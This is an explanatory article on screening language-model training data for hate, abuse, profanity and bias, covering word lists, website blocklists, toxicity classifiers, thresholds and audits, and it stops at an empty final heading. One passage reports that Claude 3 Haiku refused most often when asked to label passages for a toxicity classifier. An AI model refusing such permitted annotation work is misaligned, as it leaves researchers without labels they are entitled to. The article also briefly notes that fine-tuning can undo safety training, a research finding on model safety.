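# Screening training data for bias and profanity before deploying language models

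## What is screened, at which stage, and why

Training-data screening means scanning a language model's training text before training starts. Developers look for hateful, abusive or profane language and for skewed portrayals of groups of people. They may then delete what they find, label it, rewrite it or change how often it appears. Software does nearly all of the scanning because the datasets are far too large for people to read. People mostly set the rules and check samples of the result.

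### The datasets and who controls them

Pretraining, the first and largest stage, teaches a language model to predict text from a very large corpus and produces a base model. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen dataset, such as a company's past exchanges with its customers. Both change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A deployed system may also use retrieval documents, such as manuals, policies or web pages, which it looks up and places in the model's prompt without changing the weights. If a manual contains a slur, deleting the manual keeps the slur out of later prompts, but deleting a web page from the pretraining corpus after training has no effect on the model.

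OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the text alone at more than ten trillion tokens (a token is a word or part of one). The text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and from OpenAI's own crawler, business partners, users of products such as ChatGPT, and other AI models. Reading it all at 300 tokens a minute, without sleep, would take a person over 60,000 years.

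Only the developer of the base model can screen its pretraining corpus. A company that builds on the model controls only the fine-tuning set and the retrieval documents. Jonker and Gomstyn point out in *Purifying AI*, an IBM explainer, that harmful text can get in at any of these points. Users can also type harmful text, so a classifier called a guardrail checks prompts or outputs while the model is in use.

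### Profanity, abuse, hate and bias

IBM's filters detect hate, abuse and profanity, which it labels HAP. The three categories overlap. Profanity consists of swear words and obscene terms, whether or not they are aimed at anyone. Abuse is rude or hurtful language that bullies or demeans. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of test sentences for hate speech detectors, defines hate speech more narrowly, as abuse that targets a protected group, or its members for belonging to it.

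Their test sentences show that profanity, hate and abuse do not always occur together. "F\*cking hell, what a day" contains a swear word but attacks nobody. The statement that some named group "belong in a zoo" is hateful but contains no swear words. "You make me sick", said to one person for personal reasons, is abusive but not hateful. A filter that matches only swear words would flag the first sentence and pass the other two.

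Some filters do not distinguish between hate, abuse and profanity. *Efficient Models for the Detection of Hate, Abuse and Profanity* (Tillmann, Trivedi and Bhattacharjee, 2024) describes IBM's detector as a single classifier for all three, so a company that accepts swearing but not hate cannot separate them by its score alone.

Demographic bias is harder to see because it is a property of the whole dataset rather than of any one sentence. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 courteous stories about office life, and the 300 that mention a woman always make her somebody's assistant. A classifier that scores one sentence at a time will find nothing, because every sentence is polite. The pattern appears only when someone counts the roles women have across the stories. *Bias Analysis and Mitigation through Protected Attribute Detection and Regard Classification* (Udagawa, Zhao et al., 2025) cites a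 real case, the association of Muslims with terrorism in text from the web.

A dataset can be biased against a group by describing it negatively or by rarely mentioning it. Udagawa's team estimated that over 20% of the sentences about white people in their Common Crawl sample described them negatively, the highest share of any racial or ethnic group they compared. *A Multilingual Perspective on Probing Gender Bias* (2024) defines under-representation as the disproportionately low representation of a specific group. For example, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2026), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, counted mentions of people in samples of roughly 100,000 Common Crawl documents. They found on average 85,276 mentions of Western men and 5,292 of what they call post-colonial women, a ratio of 16 to 1. Part of that gap may come from their method, since they identified people through Wikipedia and related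 databases, which themselves hold more men and more Westerners.

The distinction matters because removing negative portrayals of a group can worsen its under-representation. Deleting every insulting sentence about a small group makes the remaining mentions less negative on average, but also makes mentions of the group even rarer. Most of the word lists and classifiers that Stranisci and Hardmeier tested removed mentions of women at a higher rate than mentions of men.

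Researchers disagree about whether under-representation is an allocational or a representational harm. In *Language (Technology) is Power*, Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues (2020) separate allocational harm, where a system unfairly distributes things like jobs or credit, from representational harm, where it demeans a group or fails to recognise that the group exists. Stranisci and Hardmeier cite that survey but classify under-representation as allocational. For screening, the label matters less than stating which problem a given measure is supposed to catch. Blodgett's team read 146 papers on "bias" in language technology and found that their motivations were often vague about what was harmful, and to whom.

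### The common procedure

Most filters that look for harmful language follow roughly the same steps:

1. Split the text into units, usually sentences or documents.
2. Give each unit a score, or simply a yes or no.
3. Flag every unit whose score exceeds a threshold.
4. Act on the flagged text.
5. Have people read a sample, to see what the filter got wrong.

Tillmann and colleagues illustrate the scoring with four variants of one sentence. "Those people are very nice indeed" scores 0.0003 on a scale from 0 to 1. The version with "very bad" scores 0.3588, the one with "shamelessly bad" 0.6120, and the one with a swear word before "bad" 0.9836. A threshold of 0.5 flags the last two versions. A threshold of 0.3 would also flag "very bad", and 0.9 would flag only the one with the swear word. The classifier doesn't determine which threshold is right, so the user has to choose one.

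IBM flags sentences that score above the threshold, then discards a document if more than a certain percentage of its sentences are flagged. If the limit were 10%, a 200-sentence chapter of a novel with four flagged sentences would be kept whole, while a ten-sentence forum post with four would be discarded. The rule is meant to remove documents that centre on hateful content, so some hateful sentences in other documents remain in the training data.

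A hypothetical batch of 10,000 sentences, 200 of them harmful, illustrates how to measure a filter's performance. The filter flags 250 sentences, and 150 of those are harmful.

- **Precision** is the share of flagged text that is truly harmful: 150 out of 250, or 60%.
- **Recall** is the share of harmful text that the filter flags: 150 out of 200, or 75%.
- **Flag rate** is the share of all text that the filter flags: 250 out of 10,000, or 2.5%.

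Raising the threshold usually improves precision but lowers recall. Accuracy is nearly useless here because a filter that flagged nothing would classify 98% of the sentences correctly.

Auditors often compute the flag rate separately for sentences that mention different groups. If a filter flags 2% of sentences about men and 4% of sentences about women, the gap needs explaining. It does not by itself prove that the filter is making mistakes, because people may write more abuse about women.

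Recall is harder to estimate than precision. A reviewer can estimate precision by reading a sample of the flagged sentences, but estimating recall also requires finding harmful sentences that the filter missed. In this example, only 50 of the 9,750 unflagged sentences are harmful, so a reviewer who read 200 of them would find about one.

All of this assumes that somebody knows which sentences are truly harmful, and people disagree. Cohen's kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce:

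κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the share of items on which they agree and pₑ is the share on which they would agree by chance, given how often each says yes. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, had two linguistics students read 500 sentences from Common Crawl and decide whether to remove each one. The students agreed 85% of the time, but kappa was only 0.46. These figures imply chance agreement of about 72%, since (0.85 − 0.72) / (1 − 0.72) is about 0.46. Two people who each marked one sentence in six for removal at random would agree that often, mostly on sentences they both kept.

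This is partly because the researchers deliberately picked many sentences on which automatic systems disagreed. They also asked the students to weigh the harm of keeping a text against the harm of removing it, which is harder than judging whether it is rude. Röttger and colleagues, who wrote their sentences to be clear-cut, got 0.93 on a version of kappa for more than two raters. Most web text is less clear-cut, and a precision figure is only as reliable as the human labels used to calculate it.

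### Eight families of filter, and what developers disclose

Stranisci and Hardmeier reviewed 55 technical reports on English language models and their datasets to find out what developers do, and sorted the strategies into eight categories.

| Family | What the developer does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Authoritative sources | Takes text only from reputable collections | BERT: Wikipedia and a corpus of books, with no further filter |
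| Document seeding | Picks web pages by a rule of thumb | OpenWebText: pages linked from Reddit with at least three upvotes |
| Quality-based | Drops pages that look too unlike a reputable sample | GPT-3 |
| Toxicity classifier | Drops text that a classifier scores as toxic | Dolma, the corpus behind OLMo |
| Rule-based | Drops text that contains a listed word or breaks another rule | C4, the corpus behind T5 |
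| URL blacklist | Drops everything from listed websites | RefinedWeb, the corpus behind Falcon |
| Human-in-the-loop | Asks people to choose sources or label examples | ROOTS, the corpus behind BLOOM: community events drew up a list of approved sites |
| Safety policy | States that it filters by its own policy | Gemini |

Developers combine these eight approaches. Google's Gemma, for example, appears under both toxicity classifiers and rules. Authoritative sources, document seeding and quality-based filters select for reputation or style rather than screen for harm, so any effect on hateful text is a by-product. "Safety policy" covers whatever a team decides internally, so it is hardly a method. Meta's Llama 3 is in this category because its developers detected toxic text without removing it and used the information at a later stage.

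The developers of another ten models in the survey, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, did not mention such filtering. Stranisci and Hardmeier see three periods in how developers have handled the issue. The makers of early models such as BERT ignored it, later teams published their filters and sometimes both the filtered and unfiltered data, and recent reports offer only generalities. Gemma's report, for example, refers to "heuristics and model-based classifiers to remove harmful or low-quality content" and gives little more detail. Stranisci and Hardmeier attribute the more open period to a critical paper from 2021, but that cannot fully explain it because their main example, C4, is older than the paper. The trend towards disclosing less is better supported than this explanation.

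Newer documents also describe screening only in general terms. The data section of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has one sentence on filtering, which mentions personal information but not hate or abuse. OpenAI's separate summary of training content says its measures against illegal content may include keyword rules, classifiers and hash-matching (comparing files with the digital fingerprints of known material), but gives no thresholds or error rates. *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) is similarly general about its automated removal of "not safe for work" content.

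*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 disclosure criteria. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40, and training data was among the most opaque topics. Some of the drop comes from changes to the index, which replaced more than half of its criteria and made others stricter. IBM still scored 95, so commercial developers can disclose a good deal when they choose to. Developers that disclose little may still filter thoroughly, but a company choosing a base model often cannot find out what they removed.

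### The case for screening before training

The basic argument for screening is that models reproduce what they learn from. Tillmann and colleagues gave RoBERTa, an older open-source model, the sentence "I don't know that Persian people are that" with the last word missing, and it ranked "stupid" as the most likely word. One prompt cannot show how often this happens, but a business would understandably not want customers to see such output.

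Two considerations count against relying on later training to correct what a model learns in pretraining. First, Udagawa and colleagues summarise a common view in the field that a model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining and that later training mainly changes its style. Second, the correction may not last. *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that safety training often affects only the first few tokens of a response, and that ordinary fine-tuning on harmless data can undo it. This is a concern for any company that plans to fine-tune a model on its own records. However, most of that evidence is about models that comply with dangerous requests, so it applies to insults and stereotypes only by analogy.

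Expert reviews support screening training data, with reservations. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites evidence that the choice of pretraining data greatly affects what models can do and tend to do, but adds that experiments on it are expensive, error-prone and slow. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), filtering seems to work better against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours, and whether a text is harmful depends on context. Hateful phrasing looks more like a behaviour than a domain, so filtering may work less well against it. Removing harmful text can even make a model less safe. Of the base models that Sam and colleagues trained, the one trained only on safe text was the least safe under standard text generation.

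## Word lists and blocked websites

The simplest filter for harmful language is a word list, which flags any sentence or document that contains a term from a fixed set. A website blocklist flags any text that comes from a listed web address. Neither method takes account of what the text means.

### How matching works

Suppose a page contains the sentence "The Scunthorpe clinic offers SEX-education classes" and the list contains "sex". A typical program would proceed as follows:

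1. Normalise the text, for example by putting it in lower case and replacing punctuation with spaces.
2. Split it into words: the, scunthorpe, clinic, offers, sex, education, classes.
3. Compare each word with the list. Here "sex" matches.
4. Drop the sentence or the whole page, depending on the rule.

Some entries are phrases, so the program has to check short runs of words as well as single words. Entries in the most widely used list are one to five words long, according to *Getting Your Indices in a Row* (2025), a paper on searching training data.

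Substring matching looks for listed words anywhere in the text, including inside other words. It would flag "Massachusetts" if the list included "ass", and "Scunthorpe" if the list included the obscenity in that name. Whole-word matching avoids these false positives but misses some profanity that substring matching catches. German, for example, writes compounds as single words, so a swear word can be part of a longer word that is not on any list.

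A word list that contains only normal spellings will miss misspellings such as "sh1t". A developer can turn digits back into letters, or flag any word that is one letter away from a listed one. The second method would catch "shiit" but would also flag "shirt".

The developer must also decide how many matches are too many. If one match is enough to remove a page, long pages are at a disadvantage. Suppose each word has the same small chance p of being on the list, independently of the others. The chance that a page of n words contains at least one listed word is then

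1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If p is 1 in 10,000, the rule removes about 4% of 400-word pages, 13% of 1,400-word pages and 63% of 10,000-word pages. In practice, swear words cluster on certain pages, so the percentages would differ, but longer pages would still have more chances to fail.

The alternative is to filter by match density, the number of listed words divided by the total number of words. Gold, Schwirjow and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Device*, used it for ELMOD, a small German and English model from the Fraunhofer research institute. They removed documents with a density above 0.005, or one word in 200, to keep those with only isolated swear words. A 1,000-word health page that uses "sex" three times has a density of 0.003 and stays. But a single match removes any text under 200 words, and a 20,000-word document can contain 100 listed words and still pass.

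### The Shutterstock list and C4

Shutterstock, a stock photography company, created the most widely used list, *Our List of Dirty, Naughty, Obscene, and Otherwise Bad Words* (2012), to keep certain words out of its search suggestions and recommendations. Staff chose the words by asking, "What wouldn't we want to suggest that people look at?" They acknowledged that the answer was subjective and varied between cultures.

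That question is reasonable for search suggestions, where a mistake does little harm because a user who doesn't see "sex education" suggested can still type it. In a training corpus, the same mistake removes pages that contain the phrase, so the model never learns from them.

In 2019, Google researchers applied the list to C4, the filtered web corpus on which they trained the T5 model. According to *Exploring the Limits of Transfer Learning with a Unified Text-to-Text Transformer* (2019), they removed any page that contained any word on the list. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, later published the corpus both with and without this step:

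| Version of C4 | Pages | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All filters except the word list | 395 million | 198 billion |
| All filters | 365 million | 156 billion |

The list removed under 8% of the pages but 21% of the text. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with roughly 430 for those that stayed. This is consistent with the one-match rule, since a longer page has more chances to contain a listed word, although pages on subjects where listed words are common may also be longer.

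The filter also affected how T5 splits words. Its developers built the model's vocabulary from the cleaned English corpus, which no longer contained the listed words, so the model splits "sex" into "s" and "ex".

### What the list removed

Dodge's team examined a random sample of 100,000 of the missing pages. They used an algorithm called k-means to sort the pages into 50 groups with similar vocabulary, giving more weight to rarer words. Only 16 groups, holding 31% of the sampled pages, were largely sexual. Others were about medicine, law, politics, religion, gaming or infant care.

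The figure shows that the list removed a great deal besides pornography, but not that the other 69% were harmless. Some of the groups corresponded to hate speech, and sorting by vocabulary cannot distinguish a racist page from a page about racism.

Next, the researchers tested whether pages that mention certain groups of people were more likely to disappear. They searched for 22 patterns, such as "lesbian", "Muslim" and "female", and calculated the pointwise mutual information (PMI) between each pattern and removal:

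PMI = log [ P(mention and removal) / (P(mention) × P(removal)) ]

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of the ratio between the removal rate among pages that mention a group and the removal rate among all pages. If a list removed 8% of all pages but 32% of those mentioning the group, the ratio would be 4 and the PMI, using base-2 logarithms, would be 2. A PMI of 0 would mean that pages mentioning the group were removed at the same rate as pages overall.

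Terms for sexual orientation, including "lesbian", "gay" and "bisexual", had the highest values, above those for racial and ethnic groups. The team read a random sample of 50 removed pages for "lesbian" and "gay". They judged 22% of the "lesbian" pages and 36% of the "gay" pages to be non-offensive or non-sexual, several of them about same-sex marriage or dating. The rest were the kind of text the list was meant to catch. With so few pages, either share could easily be off by ten percentage points.

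The figures for dialect are the best known. The researchers used a statistical model that estimates which variety of English a text is closest to, and counted how many pages of each variety the list had removed:

| Variety of English | Share of pages removed |
|---|---|
| African American | 42% |
| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

The gap is large, but the dialect labels are rough because the model that assigned them to whole web pages had learned its categories from 60 million tweets and US census data. Some listed words are also more common in one dialect than in others. Dodge and colleagues give the example of a reclaimed slur, which people consider less offensive when a Black speaker uses it. Such a word could both put a page in the African American category and trigger its removal, which would inflate the 42%.

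African American English accounts for only 0.07% of the pages in the final C4 corpus. The word list is not the main reason, since restoring everything it removed would raise that share to only about 0.11%.

Dodge's team recommended against using any blocklist on web text. Their evidence is strongest against the rule they audited, which removes an entire page if it contains a single word from a list made for search suggestions. They did not test a narrower list or a rule that removes a page only when listed words make up more than a set share of its text.

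### Lists of slurs

A list made for hate speech flags different text. Stranisci and Hardmeier compared the Shutterstock list with one derived from Hatebase, an online database of hate speech terms, which other researchers had refined in 2017 using their own hate speech data. They flagged any sentence with at least one match. These were the five most frequent matches for each list in their Common Crawl samples:

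| List | Most frequent matches |
|---|---|
| Shutterstock | dick, sex, porn, ass, nude |
| Refined Hatebase | slave, married to, blacks, dykes, of white |

The Shutterstock matches are mostly about sex and the Hatebase ones mostly about race, so the most common Shutterstock terms would be little help to a company worried about racist output. But the Hatebase list has obvious problems too, since "married to" and "of white" are ordinary phrases, and "slave" appears in any history of slavery. The count for the top Shutterstock match may also include people named Dick, because the researchers looked at text that mentions named people.

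### Website blocklists

A developer can screen a page by its web address alone. Penedo, Malartic and colleagues (2023) did this in *The RefinedWeb Dataset for Falcon LLM* because they feared that a classifier would remove too much text from minorities, and that a word list applied to page text would remove medical and legal pages.

They started from a blocklist of 4.6 million domains maintained by the Université Toulouse Capitole, originally for universities. When they ran it on 832 million pages, it matched 6.04 million, or 0.73%. They then inspected every address that had matched more than 4,000 times and found popular blogging platforms and pop culture news sites among them. Fewer than 100 domains were on the list by mistake, but they accounted for a significant share of the removed pages. The team took them off the list.

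For sites not on the blocklist, they checked the address itself against three sets of words:

| Set | Rule | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | One match anywhere, even inside a longer word or broken up by punctuation | groupsex, xvideos |
| Hard | One match as a whole word | porn, orgy |
| Soft | At least two matches | sex, webcam, escort |

The strict set matches substrings, so it includes only terms that are unlikely to appear inside harmless words. It leaves out "ass" because that would also match addresses containing "Massachusetts". The soft set blocks an address only if it contains more than one suspicious word. This protects medical and legal sites, whose addresses may contain one such word but rarely two.

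The blocklist does very little to filter out hate. About 99% of its entries are adult websites, and only 390 fall under hate and racism. It also cannot catch a racist comment on a respectable news site, because it checks only the site's address.

The opposite approach is to list the websites a developer will accept. For *MixtureVitae* (2025), an open training dataset, two of the researchers checked each domain on a list of government websites by hand. The team still had to blocklist spam sites with similar names. Checking every site by hand is practical for government domains but not for the whole web.

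### Arguments for and against lists

Checking text against a list takes little computation. Software can store the list so that looking up a word takes about the same time whether it has 400 entries or 50,000, and no model has to run. For this reason, Gold and colleagues applied their rules and lists before the steps that needed more computation. The same list and matching rule also always give the same result, and anyone can see which word caused a page to be removed.

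Word lists are also easy to edit. In *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021) adapted an existing list so that it would not remove text just for containing identity terms such as "asian" and "canadian". Changing one entry takes seconds, whereas correcting the same fault in a classifier usually means retraining it.

A list has these advantages only if it is public. Weaponized Words, a lexicon of slurs and other abusive terms, covers more than 137 languages, but its owners give access only to research teams that apply for it, so outsiders cannot easily check what it would flag.

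The main objection to a word list is that it cannot use context, so it treats every use of a word alike. Ngo and colleagues point out that it misses hateful pages that contain no listed words and flags academic pages that quote listed words. Adding more words leads to more wrongly flagged pages, because many insults are also ordinary words. *HALTT* (2026), a study of how hateful vocabulary changes over time, identified 2,503 candidate terms with at least one derogatory or offensive meaning and at least one neutral one.

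Coverage of languages other than English is also weak. Shutterstock provides 28 lists, including ones for Klingon and Esperanto but none for Bengali, Urdu or Swahili. A successor, *LDNOOBW V2*, merges lists from around the web into more than 50,000 words in 75 languages, but its compilers say that native speakers still need to review them.

The original list is also unmaintained, according to the compilers of its successor. In March 2025, the software directory Ecosyste.ms showed it with 102 open issues and no changes since August 2024. *Negative words can be harmful*, a researcher's blog post, urges people to stop using the original list but recommends a different word list instead, because lists are convenient for corpora of trillions of tokens.

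### How recent corpora use lists

Many commercial developers do not disclose their filters, so evidence on current practice comes mostly from open projects. Some of these projects still use word lists to remove text. ELMOD's developers used the German and English Shutterstock lists with their density threshold, along with the Toulouse blocklist. In the only Common Crawl release they give figures for, the website blocklist removed 1.1% of the documents that reached it and the word lists then removed 0.9%. Quality rules had already discarded more than three quarters of the German pages, probably including some profane ones. The pipeline for *Mecellem Models* (2026), a set of Turkish models for legal text, also removes profanity and filters out high-risk websites.

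Other developers have kept the website blocklist but stopped applying word lists to the page text. *FLUX* (Gowtham, Rupesh and colleagues, 2026) describes a pipeline for English web text that rejects any domain on the Toulouse list, which removed 0.26% of tokens in their sample. Applying three word lists to web addresses removed less than 0.1% more. An earlier version of the pipeline also used C4's bad-word filter on the page text. The final version dropped that filter, kept 16% more text and produced a model with a higher average benchmark score (45.45 against 44.24). The team changed several other filters at the same time, so removing the word list may have contributed little to the improvement. The benchmarks measured knowledge and reasoning, not whether the model produced more abuse.

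Website blocklists can also reduce accuracy. *Octen-WebGR* (2026) measures this effect for a search model that answers queries with web addresses. Screening the model's table of addresses, mainly against the Toulouse list's adult category, removed 2.6% of them. On searches for a particular website, the right address would rank first 58.7% of the time, down from 59.6%.

A third use is to mark or search text without deleting it. FineWeb2, a multilingual web corpus, flags documents that match a profanity list and leaves the decision to whoever uses the data. The flags don't find everything. *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?* (2026), an audit of the Slovak portion, still found several batches of adult spam. *Getting Your Indices in a Row* used the Shutterstock list and Weaponized Words as search queries to see how much harmful language was in the training data of Apertus, an open model. A false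 match in a search wastes a reviewer's time but removes nothing from the corpus.

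## Classifiers that score text for hate, abuse and profanity

A toxicity classifier learns from labelled examples to estimate how likely a text is to be toxic. Unlike a word list, it can treat the same word differently in different sentences, and it can flag an insult that contains no swear words. But it needs more computation than a list, and its mistakes are harder to trace because they don't come from a single list entry.

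### From labels to a score

Classifiers learn from texts that people have labeled. Many use the Jigsaw Toxic Comments dataset, which contains forum comments released by Jigsaw, a Google subsidiary. A comment can have one or more of six labels: toxic, severe toxic, obscene, threat, insult and identity hate.

Training a yes-or-no classifier on these comments means converting each comment's tags into a single label. In *Dolma*, Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) describe two classifiers they trained this way for the corpus behind the OLMo models. For the "hate" classifier, they counted every tagged comment as positive unless its only tag was "obscene". A comment tagged only as an insult therefore counted as hate, even if it insulted one person over a football match. For the "NSFW" (not safe for work) classifier, they counted obscene comments as positive and all others as negative, so it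 detects obscene abuse rather than sexual text in general.

During training, the classifier scores each example and a loss function measures how wrong the score is. The usual choice is cross-entropy:

loss = −ln(p)

Here p is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct label. IBM's detector gives "Those people are very bad indeed" a score of 0.3588. If a person had labelled that sentence toxic, the loss would be 1.02. The version with a swear word scores 0.9836, so its loss would be 0.02. Training adjusts the model's weights to reduce the loss, so it would raise the first score a lot and barely change the second.

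A typical classifier first produces one raw number for each label, z₁ for toxic and z₀ for harmless. A function called softmax converts them into a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(z₁ − z₀))

Working backwards from the four scores that Tillmann and colleagues published gives the gap between the two raw numbers:

| Sentence | Score | z₁ − z₀ |
|---|---|---|
| Those people are very nice indeed | 0.0003 | −8.1 |
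| Those people are very bad indeed | 0.3588 | −0.6 |
| Those people are shamelessly bad indeed | 0.6120 | 0.5 |
| The same sentence with a swear word before "bad" | 0.9836 | 4.1 |

A threshold of 0.5 corresponds to a gap of zero. This threshold separates "very bad" from "shamelessly bad", although the classifier scores them only about 1 apart, compared with 7.5 for "very nice" and "very bad". Near the threshold, a small change of wording determines whether a sentence stays in the training data.

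The choice of threshold matters more when many texts score near it. Soldaini's team found that most of their scores were close to 0 or 1, and expected any threshold between 0.1 and 0.9 to give similar results. A threshold of 0.4 removed between 5.5% and 7.3% of the web text, while a much lower one of 0.0004 removed between 29.1% and 34.9%. The team's test models generally did better on benchmarks with the lower threshold, but the team chose 0.4 because the lower one would have left them short of text.

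### fastText, BERT and large language models

The two Dolma classifiers use fastText, which takes less compute than most methods. It learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word, averages the vectors of the words in a text and computes a score from the average. Averaging loses the word order, so "the racists insulted the refugees" and "the refugees insulted the racists" would get the same score. A developer can keep some of the order by adding vectors for pairs of neighbouring words.

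BERT-type models take account of the whole sentence. In each layer, a mechanism called self-attention updates the representation of every word with information from the others, giving more weight to the most relevant ones. The models have already learned general patterns of language from unlabelled text, so developers only need to fine-tune them on labelled examples. *Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) describes a typical classifier, built with 320,000 Jigsaw comments on DeBERTaV3, a later relative of BERT. Its developers wanted to reproduce the scores of Perspective API, Jigsaw's free online scoring service, so they measured how closely its scores tracked Perspective's on 50,000 web documents. A classifier does better on this test if it also copies Perspective's mistakes.

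A large language model can classify toxic text without a labelled training set if a developer defines toxicity in the prompt. The definition is easy to change, but running such a model on every page of a pretraining corpus costs too much. Developers therefore often have a large model label a sample and then train a small classifier on those labels.

Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, did this for old books and newspapers, mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. They had tried a classifier trained on web text, but it gave higher scores to passages with many capital letters and reacted to words such as "fear" and "army". They built their own, Celadon, as follows:

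1. Annotators scored 15 passages from 0 to 3 in each of five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, ability, and violence.
2. The team compared three large models with those scores. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and tended to score too high, and GPT-3.5 tended to score too low. They chose Llama 3.1.
3. Llama labelled two million passages.
4. The team trained a small DeBERTa model on about 640,000 of them.

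Celadon labelled 100,000 passages in 5 minutes on a single GPU, while Llama took 205 minutes. Celadon was built for Common Corpus, a collection of about two trillion tokens (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025, *Common Corpus*). At that scale, a fortyfold difference in speed can determine whether screening is affordable.

Fifteen passages are a small sample for choosing a labeller. The choice matters because the small classifier learns to reproduce the large model's labels, so Celadon would probably be stricter if the team had used Claude 3 Haiku. The team checked Celadon against more of Llama's labels, which measures how closely it matches Llama but not how often Llama's labels were correct.

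Celadon's accuracy figures are also of little use, because toxic text is rare. It was 98.5% accurate at scoring discrimination based on ability, but 97.9% of the training passages had a score of 0 in that category. On a measure that adjusts for this imbalance, its result fell to 69.7%.

Large models also tend to label too much text as toxic. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in their conversational context, used GPT-4o to select the roughly 10% of discussion threads most worth annotating, on the assumption that a labeller that flags too much will miss little. Over-labelling does less harm when a person reviews the flagged text than when a program deletes it.

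Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, compared the approaches directly at Anthropic. They were looking for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so their figures don't carry over to hate speech, but the comparison of methods is useful. They used the F1 score, which combines precision P and recall R:

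F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

In tests by Chen and colleagues, a prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet reached an F1 score of 0.96, and a much smaller fine-tuned model reached 0.94. F1 is high only if both precision and recall are high. FastText was orders of magnitude cheaper to run than even the small model. Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned the corpus with the small model and tried Sonnet as a second check. This two-step filter worked worse than the small model alone. The team suspects that real web pages differed too much from the test documents, which a language model had written. A lead of 0.02 on a test set is therefore weak evidence that one classifier will filter real pages better than another.

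### IBM's small detector

IBM's hate, abuse and profanity (HAP) detectors are BERT-type models that score one sentence at a time. The English detector comes in a small version with four layers instead of the usual twelve. To make it, Tillmann and colleagues first trained a small general-purpose language model to imitate a larger one (knowledge distillation), then fine-tuned it on sentences labelled for HAP. According to Hettinga, in *A toxic language filter built for speed*, IBM found the compact design through an automated search over model designs.

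The researchers timed it against a standard BERT model that they had fine-tuned for the same task:

| | BERT-base | IBM's four-layer model | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers | 12 | 4 | |
| Numbers representing each token | 768 | 576 | |
| One prediction on an A100 GPU | 9.33 ms | 3.91 ms | 2.39× |
| One prediction on a 4-core CPU | 63.7 ms | 9.4 ms | 6.78× |
| 50 files of book text, using 8 GPUs | 1,958 s | 574 s | 3.4× |

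The speed gain is largest on ordinary CPUs, which many companies already have. At these speeds, scoring a billion sentences one by one on a single four-core CPU would take the small model 109 days and BERT-base about two years. With 100 such machines, the small model would need about a day and BERT-base about a week. Jonker and Gomstyn report similar figures, with the small model running eight times as fast as IBM's own 12-layer detector on a CPU and twice as fast on a GPU.

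IBM (2024) openly released the small version, which has 38 million parameters, but recommends the 12-layer, 125-million-parameter version for a better F1 score. IBM's *granite guardian hap 125m*, the larger model's documentation, reports a higher average than other models on eight toxicity benchmarks. The small version is more practical for a first pass over a large corpus, and the larger one could then check the text that the small one flags.

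Because the models use self-attention, IBM's researchers can also plot which words had the most weight in a decision. In the sentence that scored 0.6120, "shame", the first fragment of "shamelessly", had the most weight. Such a plot can help a reviewer start to investigate why a harmless sentence scored high, though it is less conclusive than a match on a word list.

### Languages other than English

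English has the most human-labelled examples. For other languages, IBM's researchers collected the existing labelled datasets and filled the gaps in two other ways. Their detectors cover 11 languages: Arabic, Chinese, Dutch, English, French, German, Hindi, Italian, Japanese, Portuguese and Spanish.

The researchers first used lists of toxic words to label sentences automatically. Sentences containing a listed word became positive examples, and the rest became negative examples. This produces training data quickly but teaches the classifier some of the list's errors. A sentence saying that a group of people "belong in a zoo" would count as harmless, and a medical sentence with a listed word would count as toxic. The researchers then ran a multilingual classifier over hundreds of millions of web sentences and had people check a sample of those with high scores. This check removes false positives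 but misses hateful sentences that scored low.

Second, for languages without labelled data, such as Japanese, they translated labelled English tweets and kept the original labels. The translations therefore contain the insults people use on English-language Twitter. Insults specific to Japanese would be missing, and an English insult may become milder in translation but keep the same label.

A company should check which languages its tool supports, because a product may cover fewer than the research behind it. IBM's commercial platform detects harmful content only in English, according to its documentation, *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails*.

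*Raising Bars, Not Parameters* (2026) describes building a classifier for a single language, in this case to filter Hindi text for a small language model. The developers had Qwen2.5-32B, an open multilingual model, score 320,000 Hindi documents for toxicity on a five-level scale, then trained several small classifiers on the scores. Hindi-RoBERTa, a model already trained on Hindi text, did best.

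*Apertus* (2025), the report on an open Swiss model, describes separate classifiers for nine languages. Each uses a multilingual model to turn a document into a vector and a small network to score the vector. The training data included the passages that Llama had labelled for Celadon. Those passages come from historical books and newspapers, but Apertus's developers applied the classifiers to modern web pages. Arnett's team had encountered the opposite mismatch when they tried a web classifier on old books.

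The Apertus team removed the 5% of documents with the highest toxicity scores in each language instead of setting a fixed threshold. This avoids removing far more text in one language just because its classifier gives higher scores. But languages may differ in how much toxic text they contain. If 1% of a language's documents are toxic, at least four fifths of the removed documents will be harmless, and if 10% are toxic, at least half of the toxic documents will stay.

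Classifiers can score the same insult very differently in different languages. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Perspective gave an abusive Hindi word a score of 0.10 and the same insult in English 0.97. No single threshold would work for both, so a developer should measure precision and recall separately in each language.

### From sentence scores to a document decision

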